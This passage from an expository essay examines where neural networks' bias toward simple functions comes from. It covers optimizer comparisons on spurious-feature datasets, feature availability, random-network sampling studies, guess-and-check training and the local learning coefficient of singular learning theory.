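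Training with Adam doesn't always stop a network from relying on the simpler feature. Vasudeva and colleagues also used the images that join a digit to a vehicle, but in their version the digit matched the label only 95% of the time, while the vehicle always did. On the group of test images where the network did worst, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Guessing would give 50%, so both networks still mostly followed the digit when the two halves disagreed. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy to 71% and 85%, which suggests that the Adam network had learned more about the vehicles than it used.

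They then compared the optimizers on four standard datasets of photographs and text, starting from pretrained networks. In each dataset, a misleading feature usually appears with the label.

| Collection | Label | Misleading feature | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
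| CelebA | blonde hair or not | gender | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences are related | negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mentions of race, gender or religion | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 | 73.0 | 83.7 |

Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that Adam is significantly better for the worst group. On the two photograph collections, however, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD was also much worse on average, so it may simply have trained poorly. MultiNLI provides the best evidence, because the averages are close but the worst groups differ by 13 points. Spotting a negation word is plausibly simpler than applying the correct rule, but nobody measured whether it is.

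Other optimizers may strengthen a preference for simple solutions. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) examines which solutions training can remain at once it reaches them. It compares SGD with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Solutions that use the same features for many examples are more stable under SGD than solutions that memorize examples separately, and SAM widens that difference. This result concerns where training settles and doesn't establish the order in which it learns.

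### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, kept the optimizer fixed and changed the data. Each of their examples has two hidden numbers, z₁ for a shortcut and z₂ for the feature the network is supposed to use. The experimenters set each feature's predictivity, here the probability that the sign of its number matches the label. The network sees neither number directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

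x = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions of length 1, and α₁ and α₂ are the features' amplifications. Raising α₁ spreads the examples further apart along w₁ and so makes the shortcut more available. The rule for using the shortcut is to take the sign of the input's component along w₁ (the two directions are nearly perpendicular), and this rule is the same for every value of α₁.

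Because the two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier makes some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied too much on the shortcut if it was amplified. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive than the other feature, as in one case where its predictivity was 0.85 and it was amplified 64 times as much. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

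For very wide two-layer ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for this trade-off. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its average from zero for each label, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28 and a predictivity of 0.85 to μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature should have more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size. In the same analysis, linear networks show no such bias.

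### Why scale changes the order

Hermann and colleagues tested networks after training, but a network with a single weight is enough to show how scale affects learning speed. Suppose z has a variance of 1, the target is z itself, the input is x = cz, and the network computes wx. Its output is then vz, with v = cw, and training is complete when v = 1. With squared error, gradient descent gives

dv/dt = c²(1 − v)

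The factor c appears twice because a larger input produces a larger gradient and also makes each change in the weight have a larger effect on the output. v reaches one half at time 0.69 when c = 1 and at time 0.043, sixteen times as fast, when c = 4. If a target is the sum of two independent features of the same form, gradient descent learns the amplified one first, and the experimenter can reverse the order by amplifying the other instead.

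Input scale affects sign descent less. Sign descent changes w at a constant rate, so v grows at rate c, and amplifying the input by 4 makes learning only four times as fast. Scale can also have opposite effects under two optimizers. Recording y₂ in smaller units, which made its component the first to be learned under gradient descent, makes it the last under spectral gradient descent. Its strength rises from 1 to 16, so it finishes at time 4 instead of time 1.

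Rescaling the input does not change the rule when the output is a label. When the output is a number, the network has to compute x/c, whose slope depends on c. A measure of complexity based on slope or weight size would therefore rank a faint feature as more complex than a strong one, while description length would hardly change. A researcher can use a slope-based measure to explain the effect of scale as a simplicity bias, but must then accept that changing the units of measurement changes what is simple.

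### Which controls a test needs

Hermann and colleagues also describe nesting, a way to reduce a feature's availability that increases its complexity. They pass the feature through several random layers of tanh units before adding it to the input, so the network has to undo those layers to recover it. This requires a longer formula, whereas making a feature fainter does not. Their main experiments used no nesting, so the biases they found there cannot come from a difference in complexity between the two rules.

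Any test of simplicity bias therefore has to separate complexity from scale. One control gives two features the same formula but different scales, which measures the effect of scale alone. Another gives the more complex feature the larger scale. If the network still learns the simpler feature first, scale cannot be the reason. The experimenter can then amplify the complex feature until the order reverses, and the amplification needed shows how strong the preference for the simpler feature was. The two features should be equally predictive in all these comparisons. The slab datasets partly control for scale, because all their features cover the same range. Experiments that use nesting should check that the tanh layers haven't also reduced the feature's scale.

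In images, enlarging a feature has much the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

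The argument comes close to being circular for photographs of birds. Hermann and colleagues found that networks used the background more than its predictivity justified, and concluded that the background must be more available. If availability means only whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity justifies, that conclusion restates the finding. But they then enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background, and removed its colour. Each change made the network better at classifying birds on the wrong background. These results could have turned out otherwise, because size and colour are properties of the photographs.

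### How examples help one another

The similarity of the inputs can also affect learning speed. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) studies mappings from objects to codes. A mapping is compositional if each property of the object, such as its colour or shape, determines one symbol of the code. Ren finds that networks learn simpler mappings faster, where simpler means having lower Kolmogorov complexity.

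Counting the mappings shows, without depending on any network, how large the difference in complexity can be. With three properties of four values each, there are 64 objects. There are 64! ways to give each object its own three-symbol code, so picking out one mapping takes about 296 bits. Only 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 of these mappings are compositional, so picking out one of those takes about 16 bits.

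Ren also discusses a proposal from Rae's 2023 talk, *Compression for AGI*, to use the area under a model's loss curve to estimate how well the model compresses data. This area is small when learning is fast, so using it to define simple mappings, instead of the count of mappings, would bring back the circularity of the order-based definition.

According to Ren, the speeds differ because examples can help or hinder one another. Under a compositional mapping, learning the code for a blue circle also moves the network towards the right code for a blue square, because the two inputs are similar and their codes share a symbol. If the mapping is arbitrary, that similarity often moves the network towards a wrong code.

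If this is right, the advantage of compositional mappings depends on how the inputs are encoded. Suppose the experimenter gave each object an unrelated label as its input, so that a blue circle was no more like a blue square than like a red triangle. The number of compositional mappings would stay the same, but these mappings should lose most or all of their advantage. Training networks on both encodings would show whether the advantage comes from the mappings' short descriptions or from similarity between inputs.

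### What a claim about one learner can say

Learning order changes with the optimizer and the units of measurement, so it can't define simplicity for functions in general. If "simpler" means "learned earlier," then "the weak component is simpler" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a learner and a way of encoding the data.

A function's score on an independent measure, such as average sensitivity, doesn't depend on the optimizer. The optimizer can change whether the network tends to learn functions with low scores. So these experiments show that learners have different biases, not that simplicity itself depends on the learner.

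Changing the optimizer also doesn't always change the order of learning. The order stayed the same for Hacohen and colleagues' photographs, and SGD and Adam both learned the single bit first. The clearest reversal comes from a linear network for which theory predicts it.

A claim about a specific learner can still be informative. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, so "salt is soluble" is incomplete without a solvent. Chemists can still use solubility tables to make predictions. Similarly, someone who knows the strength s of each component in a linear network can predict that gradient descent will learn it in a time roughly proportional to 1/s, and that spectral gradient descent will take a time proportional to √s. Either prediction could be wrong, and neither requires describing the component learned first as simple.

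## Networks that gradient descent never trained

If changing the optimizer changes what a network learns, the bias toward simple functions might come entirely from the optimizer. One way to test this is to study random networks, whose parameters are drawn at random and never trained. These networks have no learning order, so the order-based definition of simplicity does not apply to them. If they still compute simple functions more often than complex ones, part of the bias must come from how the architecture turns parameters into functions.

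### Drawing functions at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. They drew its parameters at random 10⁸ times and each time recorded the function as a string of 128 output bits. Some functions came up many times, although the chance of seeing any function twice would have been about 10⁻²³ if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely. The network could compute the others too, since it learned all of 1,000 randomly chosen Boolean functions perfectly when trained on them.

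They then compared each function's frequency with its Lempel-Ziv complexity K. The frequencies stayed below a ceiling that falls exponentially:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

The best fit had a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so adding 10 to K lowers the upper bound by a factor of about 14. K depends only on the output string, so frequency could have risen with K instead. Frequency also fell as other measures of complexity rose, including formula length and the critical sample ratio.

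A ceiling on how often a function appears doesn't guarantee that simple functions are common. Parity on seven bits has a very regular output string, so the ceiling allows it to be frequent, but it could still be rare. Similar ceilings hold for many other ways of turning random inputs into outputs, so the ceiling alone can't explain what is special about neural networks.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs. It made fewer errors on the rest than a learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data, unless the target was close to maximum complexity. Training took more steps for targets with higher K. Since K is defined without reference to training, this supports the claim about learning speed without circularity.

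### The bias depends on the architecture

Each unit in a network passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an activation function, such as ReLU, tanh or erf. Tanh and erf are S-shaped curves that flatten at both ends. Yang and Salman (2019) repeated the experiment in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, with 10,000 draws for each of several settings. With ReLU, a single function accounted for more than 10% of the draws. With erf and a weight variance of 4, no function appeared twice.

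But repeats are a crude sign of simplicity. About 15 million Boolean functions on seven bits can be computed with a single flat boundary through the origin. All 10,000 draws from a network could be among these functions, which are simple by the linear measure, and still include few repeats.

Yang and Salman's theory treats the output of a very wide random network as a random mixture of parities and calculates the average weight at each frequency. For the ReLU network, over 80% of the variance was at frequency zero, so a typical draw is close to a constant function. This makes the original result less informative, because nearly every measure ranks constant functions as simplest. For an erf network with 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all odd frequencies got equal weight and even ones got none. Such a network is equally likely to compute any of the 2⁶⁴ functions whose output flips when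 every input bit flips.

Every fully connected network the theory covers still has one weak bias. Among parities of odd frequency, one of higher frequency never gets more weight than one of lower frequency, and the same is true among parities of even frequency. Parity on all seven bits therefore gets no more weight than any other odd parity, even though its output string compresses well.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied more architectures, with continuous inputs. They evaluated random networks on a grid of points and measured frequency, polynomial order and Lempel-Ziv complexity, which mostly agreed. ReLU networks computed simple functions at any depth and any size of weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or the weights larger. Complexity fell or held steady with two common components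 of modern networks, residual connections (which let a signal bypass a layer) and layer normalization (which rescales the signals inside a layer). Multiplying signals together, as attention does, raised complexity, while width made no difference.

They also built a network whose parameters are the strengths and shifts of waves of every frequency. When these parameters are random, the network's output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the network is practically useless because it isn't biased toward any frequency. By contrast, untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 produced fairly compressible text, and replacing their activation function with tanh or sine made the text less compressible.

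### Weakening the bias and then training

A correlation between simplicity and good generalization could come from some other property of networks. To test this, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of networks' bias toward simple functions in their 2025 Occam's razor paper in *Nature Communications*. They drew the weights of ten-layer tanh networks with seven-bit inputs from bell curves with widths from 1 to 8. Wider curves made this bias weaker.

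At width 1, the random networks were spread almost evenly across levels of complexity, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions but halves the probability of each. At width 8, most of the random networks were complex. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, by the paper's estimate, but there were so many more complex functions that they made up most of the sample. After training on 64 inputs, the width-8 networks made many more errors on simple targets than the width-1 networks did, and both did badly on very complex targets.

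Mingard and colleagues could also predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. Averaged over training sets of m examples, the prediction is

P(K given the data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m

P(K) is the share of random networks with complexity K, and ε_K is the error rate of the best functions of that complexity. A function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has a 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples, while one that is wrong on 2% has a chance of about 27%. Neither P(K) nor the chance of fitting the examples is calculated from a trained network, yet their product matched the main trends in what an SGD variant found, for several targets and training set sizes.

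Larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, so the extra errors in the comparison between widths may not come only from the altered frequencies. The same problem affects the paper's tests on photographs and handwritten digits, where wider initializations also led to more errors after training.

### How closely training follows random sampling

The prediction works only if SGD picks each function that fits the training data about as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network a million times to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. Two runs counted as the same function if all 100 labels matched, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ possible functions.

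Drawing networks at random until one fits 10,000 digits would take far too long. The random sample was instead a million functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of very wide random networks, conditioned on the training data. It had 913 functions in common with the SGD runs. These made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random sample, and their frequencies in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

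The figure of 10³⁰ makes this agreement look more surprising than it is. Both methods misclassified fewer than two test images in 100 on average. The paper reports that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's frequency is roughly a product of 100 factors, one for each image. Much of the agreement therefore comes from both methods tending to misclassify the same images, as many different learners do.

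Still, two accurate methods don't always agree this closely. The same paper also sampled functions using the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks. These functions had a similar average error but covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs. In this experiment, random sampling matched SGD more closely than an idealized theory of gradient descent did.

The results of Das and colleagues limit this argument. Under plain SGD with a low learning rate, the strong effect of initialization width described earlier persisted after 5,000 passes through the data. The well-tuned version of SGD that removed the effect also reached the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the random initialization. The experiment shows that good training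 can erase the initial scale of the weights, but it doesn't rule out that the architecture still makes some functions easier to reach at the scale where the weights end up.

### Guessing until the data fit

Another test, called guess and check, draws real networks at random until one fits the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two recent results that seem to conflict. Peleg and Hein (2024) used guess and check on two-class tasks with at most 32 training examples, and the resulting networks generalized worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how random sampling would perform with much larger training sets, and found that it would often match or beat well-tuned SGD.

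Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Their networks had at least 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1, so they could not check every setting. Instead, they estimated how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk that becomes less likely to return to a combination the more often it has visited it. The more settings a combination has, the stronger this penalty must be to even out the visits. They then compared the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image with the test accuracy of gradient descent.

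Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, which could reconcile the earlier results. The gap between any two methods should shrink somewhat, because more examples rule out more of the functions on which they could differ.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that architecture also affects how well guess and check generalizes. The model it studies multiplies several matrices together to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements. As the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With a linear network and suitably scaled weights, guess and check improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested.

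Rank is a likely explanation. The entries of a product of two very wide random matrices behave almost like independent random numbers, so the product has no tendency towards low rank. In a product of many random matrices, one direction usually outgrows the others, which makes the product nearly rank 1. If this is right, gradient descent creates the preference for low rank in wide, shallow products, but deep products already tend towards low rank when their weights are drawn at random.

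### Choosing an activation function for the task

If the architecture supplies part of the bias, changing the architecture should help on tasks where simple functions are the wrong answer. Teney and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict whether the sum of several whole numbers, divided by M, leaves a remainder in the lower half of its range. The label alternates faster when M is smaller. ReLU networks fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but generalized only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers rescaled the inputs to those functions, and smaller values of M needed a larger scale. Since the three rules have almost the same description length, the difference in difficulty must come from something more like frequency.

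Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, went further and learned the activation function. They represented it as a chain of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function only to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured complexity afterwards, by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

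| Task | Effect of learned activation functions |
|---|---|
| Classifying images | Almost none; starting from ReLU led to a smooth variant already in wide use |
| Predicting an image's class as a number | Higher accuracy and more complex functions |
| 16 collections of tabular data | Closed the gap with decision trees; the best level of complexity varied |
| Digit joined to a photograph | Could steer the network towards the photograph |
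| Modular addition (modulo 27) | Generalized about ten times as fast |

On the joined images, the ReLU network used only the digit, as in earlier experiments of this kind. With an activation function optimized to favour the photograph, the network used the photograph much more, but with enough training it still came to rely mainly on the digit. The activation function had been optimized on examples where only the photograph gave the answer, so the experiment shows that the preference can be shifted, but not that an ordinary training set would shift it.

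The activation functions learned for modular addition looked like sine waves. Because modular addition wraps around, a network with wave-like units can express the rule more simply than a ReLU network, whose units are made of straight pieces, even though the rule is the same for both. An activation function learned on 22 such arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

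### When simple means common

Sampling random networks avoids defining simplicity by the order of learning, but it can still lead to a similar definition, in which the complexity of a function f is C(f) = −log₂ P(f), where P(f) is its frequency among random networks. Random networks then favour low-complexity functions by definition, whatever the architecture. This is Carlsmith's trivial simplicity again, with each function's share of parameter-space volume as its prior probability.

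The deep erf network shows how badly this definition can fit the ordinary meaning of "simplicity". Every function the network can produce flips its output when all the inputs flip. A constant function doesn't, so it has zero frequency and infinite complexity, but each of the 2⁶⁴ functions the network can produce has a complexity of 64 bits, however irregular its outputs are.

Pakman and colleagues make a related objection to the volume hypothesis, which holds that parameter settings that generalize well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data. They argue that volume, as a basic explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a function generalizes depends on data outside the training set. They treat the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. This account helps only if simplicity is measured by something other than volume.

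The mathematics of generalization does not supply one. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem that limits the average error of the functions that fit m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that error is at most

[ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1] / m

where P(U) is the chance that a random network fits all the examples. Take m = 64 and δ = 0.05. If one random network in a thousand fits, the limit is 30%. If all functions on seven bits are equally likely, P(U) is 2⁻⁶⁴ and the limit is 89%, which is worse than guessing.

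The formula does not include complexity. If a learner's random draws favoured irregular functions, it would get the same guarantee on targets that those draws often fit. Explaining generalization by simplicity therefore requires two more factual claims. The first is that random networks favour functions that are simple by an independent measure. The second is that real tasks have targets that are simple by that measure. Teney and colleagues' results suggest that the second claim holds better for image classification than for modular arithmetic.

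### The polynomial with 15 parameters

Researchers have had much the same argument about singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a parameter setting where the loss is at a minimum, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying a good enough setting takes about λ more bits.

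For an ordinary minimum with d parameters, λ is d/2. If some parameters can change without affecting the function, λ is smaller. With enough data, a Bayesian learner provably concentrates on the settings with the lowest λ among those that fit equally well. If a low λ also meant a simple function, this would help explain why networks generalize.

A critic of this explanation constructed a learner with 15 parameters:

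f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only training example is f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. This learner favours x⁴, although most people would call the constant function the simplest. The constant term vanishes if any of five parameters is zero, whereas the x⁴ term vanishes only if θ₁ is zero. If each parameter is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the constant term is within 0.1 of zero in about 92% of draws, while the coefficient of x⁴ is that close to zero in only 10%. Assigning the products to the powers in the opposite order would make the learner favour constants, although it could still compute the same polynomials.

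If the loss depends on the polynomial's values at five or more inputs, λ is 5/2 for all five functions, because each coefficient contributes ½ whether it is a single parameter or a product. The critic's claim that x⁴ has the lowest λ is therefore not quite right. The extra volume near x⁴ comes from a logarithmic factor that λ doesn't include.

A smaller example, the learner f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂³, makes the critic's point without this problem. Near the function x, θ₂ is close to zero, so small changes in θ₂ barely change its cube, and λ is ½ + 1/6 = 2/3. Near the constant function 1, λ is 1. If the learner is f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂³x instead, the two values swap. Both learners can compute every straight line, so the difference comes entirely from how the parameters encode the line.

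Defenders of the theory accept that such cases exist but deny that they are an objection. The local learning coefficient measures how much extra information it takes to refine an almost correct setting within a given model. They never meant it as a measure of complexity that holds for all models, which Kolmogorov complexity is supposed to be. They add that Kolmogorov complexity itself depends on the choice of programming language, and that the architecture plays a similar role for the local learning coefficient.

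The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity limits how much the choice of language can matter, but no similar guarantee applies to a ranking by λ, as the swap in the two-parameter example shows.

The defenders' stronger reply is that the polynomial is unlike a neural network. The output of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the kink between them disappears. The parameters that set its position can then vary without changing the function, until that position reaches the next kink. A function with fewer kinks therefore leaves more parameters free, so in these networks a low λ should go with a simple function. The critic agrees that this is probably true of neural networks, but points out that it depends on how they encode functions.

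The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about what it explains. Both accept that λ and an independent measure of complexity can rank networks differently, so how closely they match in real networks is an empirical question. Researchers could test this by estimating λ for networks that compute functions of known description length or sensitivity and checking whether the rankings agree.
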